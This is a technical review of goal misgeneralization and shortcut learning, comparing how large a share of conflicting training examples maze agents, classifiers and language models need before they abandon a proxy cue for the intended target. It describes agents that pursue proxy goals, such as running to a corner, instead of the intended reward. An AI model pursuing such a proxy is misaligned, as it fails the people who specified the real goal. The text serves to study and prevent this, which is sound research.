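Below these doses, the agents did worse on new distinguishing levels but still did well on ambiguous ones, so they could still get through a maze. On distinguishing levels, they also went to the corner or the dish more often or, in the third game, carried more keys, as expected of agents that pursue the proxy.

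The thresholds are approximate partly because Abdel Sadek and colleagues read them off a curve without setting a score that an agent had to reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward, also without formally specifying how low. Some test levels are unsolvable, so the best achievable score is below 1, and the natural comparison is with an agent trained only on distinguishing levels.

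In the corner game at a 1% dose, the agent saw about 16,000 levels with the cheese anywhere in the maze and still tended to go to the corner. So moving the goal a long way in a small share of levels is not always enough. The results at 1% and 10% do not show whether a 2% dose, which helped in CoinRun, would also have helped here.

An agent can also succeed in only part of a maze, which an average score doesn't show. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent per setting, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and putting the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained at higher doses reached the cheese in more of the maze, but some had blind spots, squares where they did badly despite doing well on others. An agent near the threshold may therefore pursue the cheese when it is on some squares and go to the corner when it is on others.

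### Six copies of the dish

The 1% threshold in the dish game depends on how the agent's input was designed. The input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. One grid shows the cheese, but six identical grids show the dish. Without the extra copies, the agent would have no particular reason to prefer the dish to the cheese.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, domain randomization was somewhat robust even at small doses. Adding copies of that grid made the agent much more likely to follow the dish and raised the dose needed to move it off the dish, even though the copies contain no new information and the levels and rewards stayed the same.

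The regret-based methods were much less sensitive to the number of copies. The adversary chose about the same share of distinguishing levels, presumably because a mouse on an empty dish has the same regret however many grids show the dish.

### The dose in the mixture and the dose in training

Under domain randomization, the agent trains on the dose that the designer sets. Under regret-based training, the share of distinguishing levels in the original mixture (the *nominal dose*) can differ from their share among the levels the agent actually trains on (the *experienced dose*).

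Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based methods. The first was a variant of *prioritized level replay* (PLR) that trains the agent only on levels from a store of 4,096. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them and stores those with the highest regret. In others, it trains the agent on stored levels. The second method, *ACCEL*, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training and stores the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, its edits could change walls or move the mouse, keys or chests, but could not turn an ambiguous level into a distinguishing one.

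An idealized calculation shows how PLR can raise the dose. At a nominal dose of 0.1%, 1,000 batches of 256 new levels contain about 256 distinguishing levels. A whole training run in the corner game includes about 12,000 such batches. If the agent still runs to the corner, its regret is close to 1 on most of the distinguishing levels and close to 0 on the ambiguous levels it has mastered. Nearly all of the 256 distinguishing levels therefore stay in the store, where they make up about 6% of the levels, 60 times the nominal dose. PLR also replays high-regret levels more often, which raises the experienced dose further.

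At a nominal dose of 0.001%, the same run would draw only about 31 distinguishing levels. Even if PLR kept them all, they would fill less than 1% of the store. Once ACCEL finds one level with the cheese away from the corner, it can get around this shortage by making many copies with different walls and starting squares.

The measured shares are consistent with this account. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels, averaged over training, and plotted the results without listing numbers. This experienced dose was above the nominal dose in every game, except in keys and chests under one method of estimating regret, and it fell as the nominal dose fell. The original mixture therefore still matters in practice, although Theorem 2's result does not depend on it.

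### Two ways to estimate regret

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of getting it. *Max-latest* uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. *Oracle-latest* uses the true maximum, which a separate program finds by solving the level. Both then subtract the agent's current average return.

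Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the agent always runs to the corner and stays there. The true maximum, and therefore the oracle estimate, is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. If the agent has never reached the cheese in this level, the max-latest estimate is zero, and the adversary has no reason to keep the level. If the agent once reached the cheese after 100 steps, the estimate is about 0.91. Max-latest can therefore detect a failure only after the agent has succeeded in that level, perhaps by luck.

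In the corner game, every combination of method and estimator was robust at a dose of 1%, a tenth of what domain randomization needed, and some were robust at lower doses. Across the three games, PLR with max-latest was generally the least robust. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust and succeeded at every positive dose tested. At 0.001%, it would have drawn about 16 distinguishing levels from the mixture during a training run on the corner game. The other distinguishing levels it trained on were edited copies.

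The nominal-dose threshold for the corner game and for keys and chests thus falls from about 10% to 0.001% or less when only the training method changes and the network, reward and original mixture of levels stay the same. The experienced dose probably varies much less. If only the experienced dose mattered, agents with the same experienced dose should do equally well under every method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot experienced doses and scores in separate graphs and do not make this comparison.

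ACCEL with max-latest failed in keys and chests, where it did worse than domain randomization. To score well in a distinguishing level, the mouse has to pick up keys and then find three chests among the walls. It is unlikely to do that by chance, so the highest recorded return stays low and the adversary underestimates the regret. A lucky high score is more likely in an ambiguous level, which has ten chests. ACCEL's copying then becomes a disadvantage, because it fills the store with variants of ambiguous levels.

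The oracle avoids this error, but few real tasks have one. In keys and chests, the oracle compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. A designer who can solve every level exactly may not need to train an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the oracle to simulate better estimators than current ones, so its success at 0.001% shows what accurate regret estimates could achieve, not what current methods can do in general.

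### Training for longer

All methods trained on the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, also played extra levels to estimate regret, so their runs in the corner and dish games took about 80 minutes instead of 40. To test whether more training would close the gap, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in the dish game from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps.

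At a dose of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped going to the dish after the first 200 million steps. As in the Boolean tasks, the threshold depended on how long training ran. At lower doses, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of most regret-based methods at 200 million.

The counts suggest a simple reason for the difference between doses:

| Dose | Training steps | Distinguishing levels seen | Result in the dish game |
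|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | goes to the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,600 | still tends to go to the dish |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | 11,700 | mostly goes to the cheese |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | still tends to go to the dish |

The two successful runs had more than 10,000 distinguishing levels, and the two unsuccessful ones had fewer than 2,000. This fits the idea that the agent needs a certain number of distinguishing levels, whatever share of all levels they make up. It does not prove it, because four settings with three seeds each cannot separate the effect of the count from the effect of the dose. A run at 0.01% would need about 15 billion steps to include as many distinguishing levels as the run at 0.1%.

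The timing of the distinguishing levels may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one shape and color, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects to see which it preferred. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued the second object's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

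This suggests that distinguishing levels may have less effect once an agent has learned the proxy, since the proxy keeps earning reward in the ambiguous levels. Brown and Young did not test this directly, because they did not vary the share of distinguishing levels and trained each agent with only one seed. The effect could matter for regret-based training, where the share of distinguishing levels an agent sees changes as it learns. The adversary cannot detect that an agent ignores the cheese until the agent has become good at something else.

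### Edits that work from a dose of zero

If the original mixture has no distinguishing levels, PLR cannot find any, and neither can a version of ACCEL whose edits leave the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compared four kinds of edit, each of which makes 12 small changes to a level.

| Edits | Can they make an ambiguous level distinguishing? |
|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | never |
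| Constant | the last change resets the level's type, making it distinguishing with probability α |
| Binomial | each change has a 1 in 12 chance of resetting the type in the same way |
| Unrestricted | the last change places the goal at random, whatever α is |

(In keys and chests, the unrestricted edit instead makes either keys or chests scarce with equal probability.)

Unrestricted edits filled the store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either way of estimating regret, and could prevent goal misgeneralization at that dose. The agent therefore experienced a dose above zero, although the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The designer could set this up without knowing that the corner was a proxy, but had to let the program move the cheese. Someone who had never thought of the cheese's position as something that could change might leave that edit out.

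Constant edits did worse than identity edits, even though they can turn ambiguous levels into distinguishing ones, which identity edits can't do. They did worse because they also turn distinguishing levels into ambiguous ones. At a dose of 0.1%, this happens in 99.9% of constant edits to distinguishing levels, so ACCEL can hardly ever copy the rare ones it finds. Binomial edits leave a level's type unchanged about 35% of the time, and their results fell in between. At low doses, being able to copy a distinguishing level mattered more than having a small chance of creating one.

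A last variation limited how far from the corner the cheese could be placed in the distinguishing levels, from the corner square alone up to the whole maze. The regret-based methods chose these levels more often than they appeared in the training mixture, and in some cases the agents learned to reach cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly at every size of region, so its dose must have been below the threshold from the start. The experiment therefore cannot show whether placing the cheese farther away lowers the threshold under ordinary training, the question left open by the original maze.

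## The doses compared across domains

A mouse agent trained on a fixed mixture of mazes kept running to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. RoBERTa-base stopped relying on title case when 0.1% of its training sentences conflicted with that cue. The gap is far wider in number of examples, at up to 156,000 mazes against 10 sentences. The two experiments differ in almost everything that can affect a dose, so the gap doesn't show that finding cheese is a more complex goal than spotting an irregular verb.

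### The main experiments in one table

The number sequences and grammar tasks come from Lovering and colleagues, the MSGS tasks from Warstadt and colleagues, the Boolean functions from Qiu and colleagues, CoinRun from Langosco and colleagues, and the three mouse games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Min and colleagues ran the MNLI experiment, Cruz and colleagues ran the GPT-2 experiment with rewards, and Ahuja and colleagues ran the question formation experiment. Where the threshold is a range, the lower end is a dose that failed and the upper end is a dose that worked.

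| Task and learner | Target / proxy | Training set | Nonzero doses tested | Criterion | Threshold dose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, LSTM | contains 1 / contains 2 | 200,000 | 0.1–50% | no errors | 0.1% or less | 200 or fewer |
| Number sequences, LSTM | first equals last / contains 2 | 200,000 | 0.1–50% | no errors | none up to 50% | none up to 100,000 |
| Grammar, four pretrained networks | 20 pairs | 2,000 | 0.1–50% | F-score above 0.99 | 0% to at most 50%, by pair | 0 to at most 1,000 |
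| MNLI, BERT | who did what to whom / shared words | 392,702 plus additions | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3% | all subject-object swaps correct | 0.03–0.1% | 101–405 |
| MSGS, RoBERTa-base | irregular verb / title case | 10,000 | 0.1, 0.3, 1% | high bias score, no cutoff | 0–0.1% | up to 10 |
| MSGS, RoBERTa with 100 million or 1 billion words | irregular verb / title case | 10,000 | 0.1, 0.3, 1% | high bias score, no cutoff | 0.3–1% | 30–100 |
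| Review writing, GPT-2 with rewards | high rating / "review" | 24,576 | up to 50% | high reward on proxy-only prompts | 5% or less | 1,229 or fewer |
| Question formation, small transformer | main / first auxiliary | 110,000 | 9% | all conflicting questions correct | 9% or less | 10,000 or fewer |
| Boolean functions, two-layer network | harder / easier function | 10,000 new per epoch | 1–50% | correlation of 0.95 | none found; slow below about 20% | grows with training |
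| CoinRun agent | coin / right-hand end | 100,000 levels | 2, 3, 6, 11% | none set | large effect at 2% | 2,000 levels |
| Corner maze, fixed mixture | cheese / corner | 1.56 million levels | 0.001–10% | average return, no cutoff | 1–10% | 16,000–156,000 |
| Dish maze, fixed mixture | cheese / dish | 1.56 million levels | 0.001–10% | average return, no cutoff | 0.1–1% | 1,600–16,000 |
| Keys and chests, fixed mixture | chests / keys | 3.1 million levels | 0.001–10% | average return, no cutoff | 1–10% | 31,000–312,000 |

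### What a dose of 0.1% amounts to

The same 0.1% is 2 sentences in the grammar tasks, 10 sentences in MSGS and 200 examples in the number sequences. In the corner maze it is about 1,600 levels by the end of training.

These numbers count distinct examples, but training usually repeats each one several times and updates the network's parameters once per batch. Lovering and colleagues used batches of 128 in both of their experiments, so at a dose of 0.1% about one batch in eight contains a conflicting example, whether the training set holds two of them, as in the grammar tasks, or 200, as in the number sequences. In the grammar tasks, the same two sentences recur on every pass through the data, so a network could simply memorize them, whereas in the number sequences the conflicting examples vary among 200 different ones. Warstadt and colleagues used batches of 16, so the same dose reaches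 only about one batch in 60.

A fixed training set contains a fixed number of conflicting examples. In the mouse games and the Boolean tasks, a program generates new examples throughout training, so the designer sets the dose and the length of training determines the number. CoinRun is in between because its 100,000 levels are fixed but the agent plays them repeatedly. Counts from these experiments are therefore hard to interpret without the length of the run.

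### Obstacles to a direct comparison

A network that handles every ambiguous example correctly and 90% of the conflicting ones would fall below the threshold in two domains and above it in the other two. In the grammar tasks it would wrongly accept 100 of the 1,000 proxy-only sentences, giving an F-score of 0.95 when 0.99 is required. In the Boolean tasks its correlation with the target would be 0.90, short of the required 0.95. But on MSGS its bias score would be about 0.8, which most readers would take as a clear preference for the target, and an agent that reached the cheese in 90% of the distinguishing levels would probably pass as robust on a graph of average returns.

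The tests also differ in difficulty. MSGS tests networks on new templates and words, so some of its dose may be needed to teach them to recognize the target in unfamiliar sentences rather than to move them off the proxy.

Conflicting examples can also change the balance of labels. All of Lovering and colleagues' conflicting examples are labeled "no", so adding them lowers the share of "yes" labels from 50% to 45% at a dose of 10% and to 25% at a dose of 50%. Warstadt and colleagues' conflicting sentences come with both labels, so the balance stays even. This matters because in Jha and colleagues' regressions on number sequences, the share of "no" labels was a significant predictor of accuracy on both kinds of conflicting sequence. The effect of a large dose of proxy-only examples may therefore come partly from the added "no" labels.

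For agents, the stated dose is usually too high, because moving the goal doesn't always make it conflict with the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by counting a level as distinguishing if at least one of the best ways to pursue the proxy earns clearly less of the intended reward. Other equally good ways may lose nothing, which is why the full name of such a level includes the word "possibly". In CoinRun, when 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, an agent pursuing the proxy may hit the coin by accident in some of them, so perhaps only about 0.8% of levels separate the two goals.

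Differences in how heavily training penalizes following the proxy may explain part of the gap between games and labeled data. Suppose a classifier trained at a dose of 0.1% gives the proxy's answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is about 6.9 on each conflicting example and 0.001 on each ambiguous one (using natural logarithms), so the one conflicting example in every thousand accounts for about 87% of the total loss. In a game whose returns lie between 0 and 1, following the proxy on the one distinguishing level in every thousand lowers the average return by at most 0.001.

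A label also gives the network the right answer whatever its response, whereas a level gives no reward until the agent happens to reach the goal. The hundredfold gap on "contains 1" between the transformer that Cruz and colleagues trained with rewards and the LSTM trained on labels fits this explanation, but the two networks also differed in design.

The tested doses are spaced too widely to compare thresholds precisely. The published thresholds for the dish and corner games are about 1% and 10%, but based on the ranges in the table, the true values could be nearly equal or differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

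### Patterns that recur

Some regularities survive these problems because they hold within single experiments, where the criterion and the training set stay the same.

When the target is about as easy to learn as the proxy, a tiny dose can have a large effect. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, ten proxy-only sequences, a dose of 0.005%, were nearly enough for "contains 1". The smallest nonzero dose that Lovering and colleagues tried on the same cues was twenty times larger, so the threshold in the first row of the table could be far too high. Many of Jha and colleagues' training sets also had target-only sequences, which may have helped. The pretrained networks needed no conflicting examples on some grammar pairs.

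When the target is much harder, even a dose of 50% can fail, as it did for Lovering and colleagues' LSTMs on "first equals last" and on 9 of the 20 grammar pairs.

The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from tasks where someone measured how easy each cue is. Nobody has published description lengths for the mouse games or CoinRun, and it would be circular to conclude that the cheese is a hard target because the mouse needed a 10% dose.

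Third, most of the change tends to happen within a narrow part of the tested range. Warstadt and colleagues saw the target overtake the proxy between two neighboring doses, which they describe as a phase transition. Agents in the mouse games also did well down to some dose and got worse below it. These changes may look steeper than they are, because neighboring doses differ by a factor of three to ten and the graphs have logarithmic axes. A smooth rise from 1% to 10% looks abrupt on such a graph. An average can also hide a split between runs, as in question formation. But the agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze improved gradually as the region where the cheese could appear grew.

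### Whether the count or the share matters

Applying a published dose to a training set of a different size requires knowing whether to keep the number of conflicting examples constant or their proportion. If 10 conflicting sentences in 10,000 were enough, a training set of a million sentences would need 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Among the rows that give a threshold for a single pair of cues, the upper ends of the shares range from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold spread. The corresponding counts range from 10 to 312,000, a spread of more than thirty-thousandfold. The shares vary less mostly because researchers tested similar percentages on training sets of very different sizes, so the smaller spread does little to favor the share over the count.

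Jha and colleagues' fixed starting set left this question open, but their regressions do include the total size of the training set, which had no significant effect on accuracy in either conflicting cell once they had accounted for the counts. The test was too weak to show that the count matters rather than the share. The total could only grow from 200,000 to 400,000, and on a logarithmic scale it varied about a fifteenth as much as each count. If only the share mattered, the total's coefficient in the regression for proxy-only accuracy should be about −0.02. The estimate was −0.13, and even that was not significant.

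A proper test would vary the two quantities separately:

| | 100 conflicting examples | 1,000 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples in total | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 examples in total | 0.1% | 1% |

If the count decides the outcome, the two networks in each column should behave alike, whereas if the share decides it, the two networks at 1% should behave alike. None of the experiments in the main table tests every combination in this grid. An experimenter who did would also have to choose whether to match the number of passes through the data or the number of training steps. With equal passes, the larger set gets ten times as many steps, and with equal steps, the network sees each example in the larger set a tenth as often.

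The closest evidence at a fixed share comes from the dish game, where a dose of 0.1% mostly worked once the run was longer. The agent saw over seven times as many distinguishing levels as in the shorter run, but it also had over seven times as much training, so the larger number of distinguishing levels may not be why the dose worked.

The Boolean tasks separate the two a little better. A dose of 1% was enough with an endless supply of new examples, while 10% was not enough with a fixed set of staircase examples. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a proxy raises the number of examples needed to learn the target. But networks trained on the fixed set also fell well short at a dose of 50%, where the proxy is useless. Much of the shortfall at 10% therefore comes from having too few examples of any kind.

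### Minority groups in photographs

Image classification studies have instead kept the number of conflicting examples fixed and increased their influence. Researchers in this field call conflicting examples *minority groups* and usually report accuracy on the group where the network performs worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, the target is whether a bird is a landbird or a waterbird, and the background is a proxy because most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds over water.

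Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Both used the same training images. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. The conflicting photographs were no more numerous, but they had more weight, and that was enough for a gain of about 22 points. (Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Izmailov and colleagues chose the settings for group DRO by worst-group accuracy and did not do this for ordinary training.)

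They then discarded each network's last layer and trained a new one on held-out photographs with equal numbers from every group. The ordinary network rose to 91.1%, and the group DRO network stayed at about 90%. Ordinary training had evidently taught the network to tell the birds apart, perhaps with help from its pretraining on ImageNet. Its original last layer weighted bird and background wrongly, and retraining that layer on balanced photographs corrected the weighting.

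Extra weight doesn't always have a lasting effect. Izmailov and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on each group according to its size, but on several datasets results got worse as training went on, so they had to stop it early. This may be because once a network has memorized the few conflicting photographs, their loss is close to zero and multiplying it changes little.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives a reason to expect memorization to depend on the share of conflicting examples. On image datasets and synthetic data, larger models had a lower average error but a higher error on the worst group, because they relied on the proxy. The paper's intuition is that a large model is more likely to use the proxy and memorize the minority that conflicts with it when the majority makes up a larger fraction of the data. If so, adding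 ambiguous examples could do harm even with the number of conflicting ones fixed, and discarding ambiguous examples should help. Izmailov and colleagues note that cutting all groups to equal size, which raises the share of conflicting examples without adding any, is a strong method on some benchmarks.

A well-known scaling law implies the opposite. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on a group *g* as

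$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group, *n* is the total, and the other symbols are constants that cannot be negative. The share appears nowhere except through these two numbers. Take invented values of 1 for σ² and τ², ½ for both exponents and 0 for δ. With 100 group members among 10,000 examples, the error is 0.11. Adding 90,000 examples from other groups lowers it slightly to 0.103, although the group's share has fallen to a tenth. If the group also grows to 1,000, which restores the original share of 1%, the error falls to about 0.035.

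Rolf and colleagues find that this law captures the main trends in their data, but their groups can be of any kind, such as demographic categories, and more data from other groups may help or be irrelevant. Ambiguous examples, by contrast, reward the proxy, and the law has no term that would let them raise the error. It may therefore describe how quickly a network learns from a group's own examples but mispredict the effect of a proxy.

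The results on weighting carry over to some extent. Giving small groups extra weight can help, but less than starting with a better-proportioned training set. Each example in a group that makes up 0.1% of the data needs a weight of 500 for the group to have the influence of half the data. The outcome then depends heavily on which few examples the group happens to contain. Increasing their weight does not add variety, as new examples would.

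The number of conflicting examples needed may also vary from case to case. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports, across several datasets and models, that a subgroup's share of the training data strongly affects its accuracy in some cases and has no effect in others. The paper predicts whether the share will matter from how well the network's internal representations separate the subgroups.

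These findings suggest that the number of conflicting examples and their share of the training set have different effects. On Waterbirds, the network had already learned to recognize the target, and increasing the weight of the conflicting photographs was enough to move it off the proxy cue. When the network hasn't yet learned the target, as in the staircases, it seems to need more distinct conflicting examples, and a higher share of them in a small set can't fully make up for having too few. No experiment has tested this difference directly.

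Until a study shows whether the count or the share of conflicting examples matters, the cautious way to apply a dose to a training set of another size is to keep both at least as high as in the original, assuming the same network and cues. For a larger set, this means keeping the same share, which raises the count. A share of 0.1%, for example, is 1,000 conflicting sentences in a million. For a smaller set, it means keeping the same count, which raises the share.

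## Whether the dose measures the complexity of a cue

In these experiments, the number of conflicting examples a network needs is mostly not a measure of how much more complex the target is than the proxy, because it also depends on things unrelated to complexity, such as the training method and how prominently each cue appears in the input. If training favors simple rules, a network should need more conflicting examples when the target is much more complex than the proxy. For an idealized learner, the number measures the difference in complexity exactly.

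### An ideal learner that prefers short rules

Suppose a learner chooses between only two rules, the target *T* and the proxy *P*. Each rule has a length *L*, the number of bits needed to write it down. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each rule a probability proportional to 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves that probability. The learner also assumes that each label has a small chance ε of being wrong.

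An ambiguous example doesn't help the learner choose, because both rules predict the same label. On a conflicting example, the target gives the observed label a probability of 1 − ε, and the proxy gives it only ε. After *k* conflicting examples, the odds in favor of the target are

$$\frac{p(T \mid D)}{p(P \mid D)} = 2^{-(L_T - L_P)} \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}$$

so the target becomes the more probable rule once

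$$k > \frac{L_T - L_P}{\log_2 \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 1%, each conflicting example supplies log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits of evidence. If the target takes 50 more bits to write down than the proxy, seven conflicting examples (46 bits) are too few and eight (53 bits) are enough. The formula does not include the number of ambiguous examples, so eight conflicting examples are enough in a training set of any size.

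This is the best case for inferring complexity from these experiments. Anyone who knew ε could calculate the gap in bits from the number of examples, rather than from the dose. The result would be the difference in complexity between two cues, not the complexity of either one. The number of examples would also depend on ε, the learner's assumed rate of wrong labels. For the same 50-bit gap, the learner needs 16 examples if ε is 10%, but only four if it is 0.01%.

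A learner that has to reproduce every label exactly can either learn the target or keep the proxy and add a list of exceptions. Identifying one example among *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits, and with only two possible labels, the correct label needs no extra bits. At *N* = 10,000 each exception takes 13.3 bits, so three take 40 bits and four take 53. If the target takes 50 more bits to describe than the proxy, it becomes the shorter description at the fourth conflicting example. (Ignoring the order of the list would save a few bits and could raise the number to five.) In a training set of a million, each exception takes 20 bits and three are enough. Networks that memorize conflicting examples do something similar, though memorizing an example may take them more or fewer than log₂ *N* bits.

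The theorem about returns by Abdel Sadek and colleagues leads to a very different prediction, that an agent can keep following the proxy as long as the share of distinguishing levels is within the loss that training tolerates. The table compares the three accounts for a 50-bit gap. The last column assumes that an agent that follows the proxy loses all the reward in every distinguishing level.

| Training examples or levels | Ideal learner, 1% label noise | List of exceptions | 1% of the return tolerated |
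|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 6 | just over 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 4 | just over 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 3 | just over 10,000 |

Doubling the gap to 100 bits would change the middle row to 16 and 8 but leave the 100 in the last column unchanged, because the theorem doesn't depend on complexity. If real networks behaved as in that column, the dose would measure how precisely training optimizes the reward.

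### The same cues, trained differently

A measure of a cue's complexity should not depend much on the length or method of training, but the threshold dose depends on both. Longer training lowered the threshold in the dish maze and in the Boolean tasks. In the corner maze, changing the training method lowered it from about 10% to 0.001%, with the same two goals and the same network.

Which words a network is trained to predict can change which rule it learns. When Ahuja and colleagues varied the training objective on question formation, networks that predicted every word averaged about 76% on conflicting questions. The same kind of network, trained on the same text but predicting only the words of the question, averaged at most 60% across many network sizes. GRUs, an older type of network, showed a similar difference.

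A proponent of simplicity bias can reply that the hierarchical rule is simpler only as part of a description of the whole text. But then simplicity depends on the data and the objective together, so the same cue can be the simpler one in one experiment and the more complex one in another.

For the ideal learner, the threshold count must also stay the same as the training set grows, which is still untested.

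### Pairing a cue with different rivals

If the number of conflicting examples needed to move a network between two cues measured the difference in their lengths in bits, these numbers would also be additive. For example, if 20 examples move a network from cue A to cue B, and 30 move it from B to C, then about 50 should move it from A to C. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, the lengths of the nine cues would determine the thresholds for all 20 pairs. The counts they tested (10, 30 and 100) are too far apart to check this.

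Description lengths, measured by training a network on one cue at a time, allow a partial check. Lovering and colleagues measured the description length of the same grammatical rule (the target) several times, in sentences built around different proxies. The table gives the target's description length in bits for their simpler sentences.

| Proxy in the sentences | BERT: filler-gap | BERT: polarity items | GPT-2: filler-gap | GPT-2: polarity items |
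|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 443 | 300 | 614 | 240 |
| Particular words | 223 | 225 | 337 | 345 |
| Singular nouns | 299 | 292 | 346 | 335 |
| Tense | 278 | 220 | 417 | 258 |

The ranking is fairly consistent. For both networks, the filler-gap rule takes more bits with three of the proxies and slightly fewer with the fourth. The number of bits is much less stable. BERT needs twice as many for the filler-gap rule in one set of sentences as in another, and the LSTM's figures for simple agreement run from 1,581 to 5,872. This variation probably comes from the sentences, since a rule can be harder to pick out of a long sentence than a short one. Each figure therefore describes a rule in a particular set of sentences.

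When Jha and colleagues shrank the vocabulary of their number sequences, even the ranking no longer held. The smaller vocabulary changed how hard the targets were to adopt but hardly changed their order of difficulty when trained alone.

### Checking against bits that nobody had to train for

Parities allow a stricter test because they can be counted. Specifying a group of four coordinates out of 20 takes log₂ 4,845, or 12.2 bits, and a group of ten takes 17.5 bits. The difference is 5.3 bits, so an ideal learner that expects 1% of labels to be wrong would switch from the first parity to the second after a single conflicting example. At a dose of 1%, Qiu and colleagues' network was trained on 100 conflicting examples in every epoch, yet it took far longer to learn the target than it did at high doses.

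Working backwards from published thresholds also gives implausible results. The table assumes 1% label noise throughout.

| Experiment | Conflicting examples needed | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, irregular verb over title case | up to 10 | up to 66 bits |
| RoBERTa with less pretraining, same cues | 30–100 | 200–660 bits |
| Mouse in the corner maze, cheese over corner | 16,000–156,000 levels | 106,000–1,030,000 bits |

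The first two rows concern the same pair of cues, so at least part of the difference must come from the network. The implied gap in the last row, up to 130 kilobytes, is absurdly large, because a program that finds the shortest path to a piece of cheese takes a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. A level probably supplies much less evidence than a label, but converting levels into bits requires knowing how much evidence a level supplies, which can't be determined from the threshold alone.

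The LSTM trained on number sequences departs from the ideal learner in another way. It answers yes only if the sequence contains a 2 *and* the first number equals the last. This rule is longer than the target, which is the second condition alone, and fits the training data no better. A learner that preferred short rules would have dropped the condition about the 2.

The grammar comparison by Ahuja and colleagues is the most encouraging case, because they calculated the lengths without training a network and the totals matched the transformers' behavior on both datasets. On the larger dataset, the linear grammar's total exceeds the hierarchical grammar's by 229 nats (about 330 bits), so at 1% noise, roughly 50 examples that fit only the linear rule should be enough to reverse the preference. This estimate is rough because they counted each sentence type only once. Their own test in the question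 task used 10,000 such examples, and no one has tried anything near 50.

### Whether description length is independent of the dose

The correlations in the grammar tasks do not by themselves link dose to complexity, because description length itself comes from a learning curve. They show that the cues a network learns quickly in isolation are also the ones it adopts on little evidence. Attributing both to simplicity requires a measure of simplicity other than how quickly the network learns.

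The two measurements overlap especially closely for the target. Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length by training each network to tell "both" sentences from proxy-only ones, which is the same distinction that conflicting examples teach. It would be surprising if a network that needed many sentences to learn the distinction for the first measurement needed only a few for the second.

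Two findings weaken this objection. With number sequences, Lovering and colleagues could also measure the targets without proxy-only examples, and the four targets came out in the same order of difficulty. The overlap also can't explain the role of the proxy's description length, which comes from a different comparison and, in the original analysis, predicted BERT's thresholds better than the target's description length did.

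Unlike the separate measurements, the main experiment includes a rival cue that already fits most of the labels. It is therefore a real finding that the measurements predict the outcome in four pretrained networks, and a designer can use them to estimate roughly how many conflicting examples to collect. But they predict one kind of learning from another, and the prediction would be just as useful if neither kind had anything to do with complexity.

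The form of the relationship is also inconclusive. For the ideal learner, the number of conflicting examples needed depends on the difference between the two description lengths, not on their ratio. In the grammar tasks, the difference and the ratio predict the thresholds about equally well. When Lovering and colleagues used the area under the loss curve instead of description length, the difference predicted the thresholds better than the ratio for T5 (−0.88 against −0.81) but worse for BERT (−0.57 against −0.64).

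A rank correlation tests only the order of the thresholds, so a better test would also compare their sizes with the formula. BERT's largest gap on any of the 20 pairs is 415 bits, for the filler-gap rule with sentence length as the proxy. At 1% noise, that comes to 63 conflicting sentences, or about 3% of the training set. If BERT behaved like the ideal learner, it should never need more than 5%, the next dose tested.

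### Learning time and availability

Learning time, an alternative to description length as a measure of complexity, can rank cues in the opposite order. Specifying a parity of six coordinates out of 20 takes 15 bits, while a staircase of six takes about 25 because the order of its coordinates also matters. But networks learn high-degree staircases much faster than high-degree parities. If the number of conflicting examples needed follows learning time, a target that takes more bits to specify could need fewer of them.

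Ease of learning can change even when the rule stays the same. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, or how often it gives the correct label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They build each synthetic input from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it less often or, in some experiments, equally often. They multiply each number by a scale factor and a random direction in 100-dimensional space, then add the results. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

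Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 such inputs and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They scored each network from −1, if it followed only the core feature, to +1, if it followed only the shortcut. They then subtracted the score of the best possible classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut because the core feature is sometimes wrong. They call the difference the *shortcut bias*.

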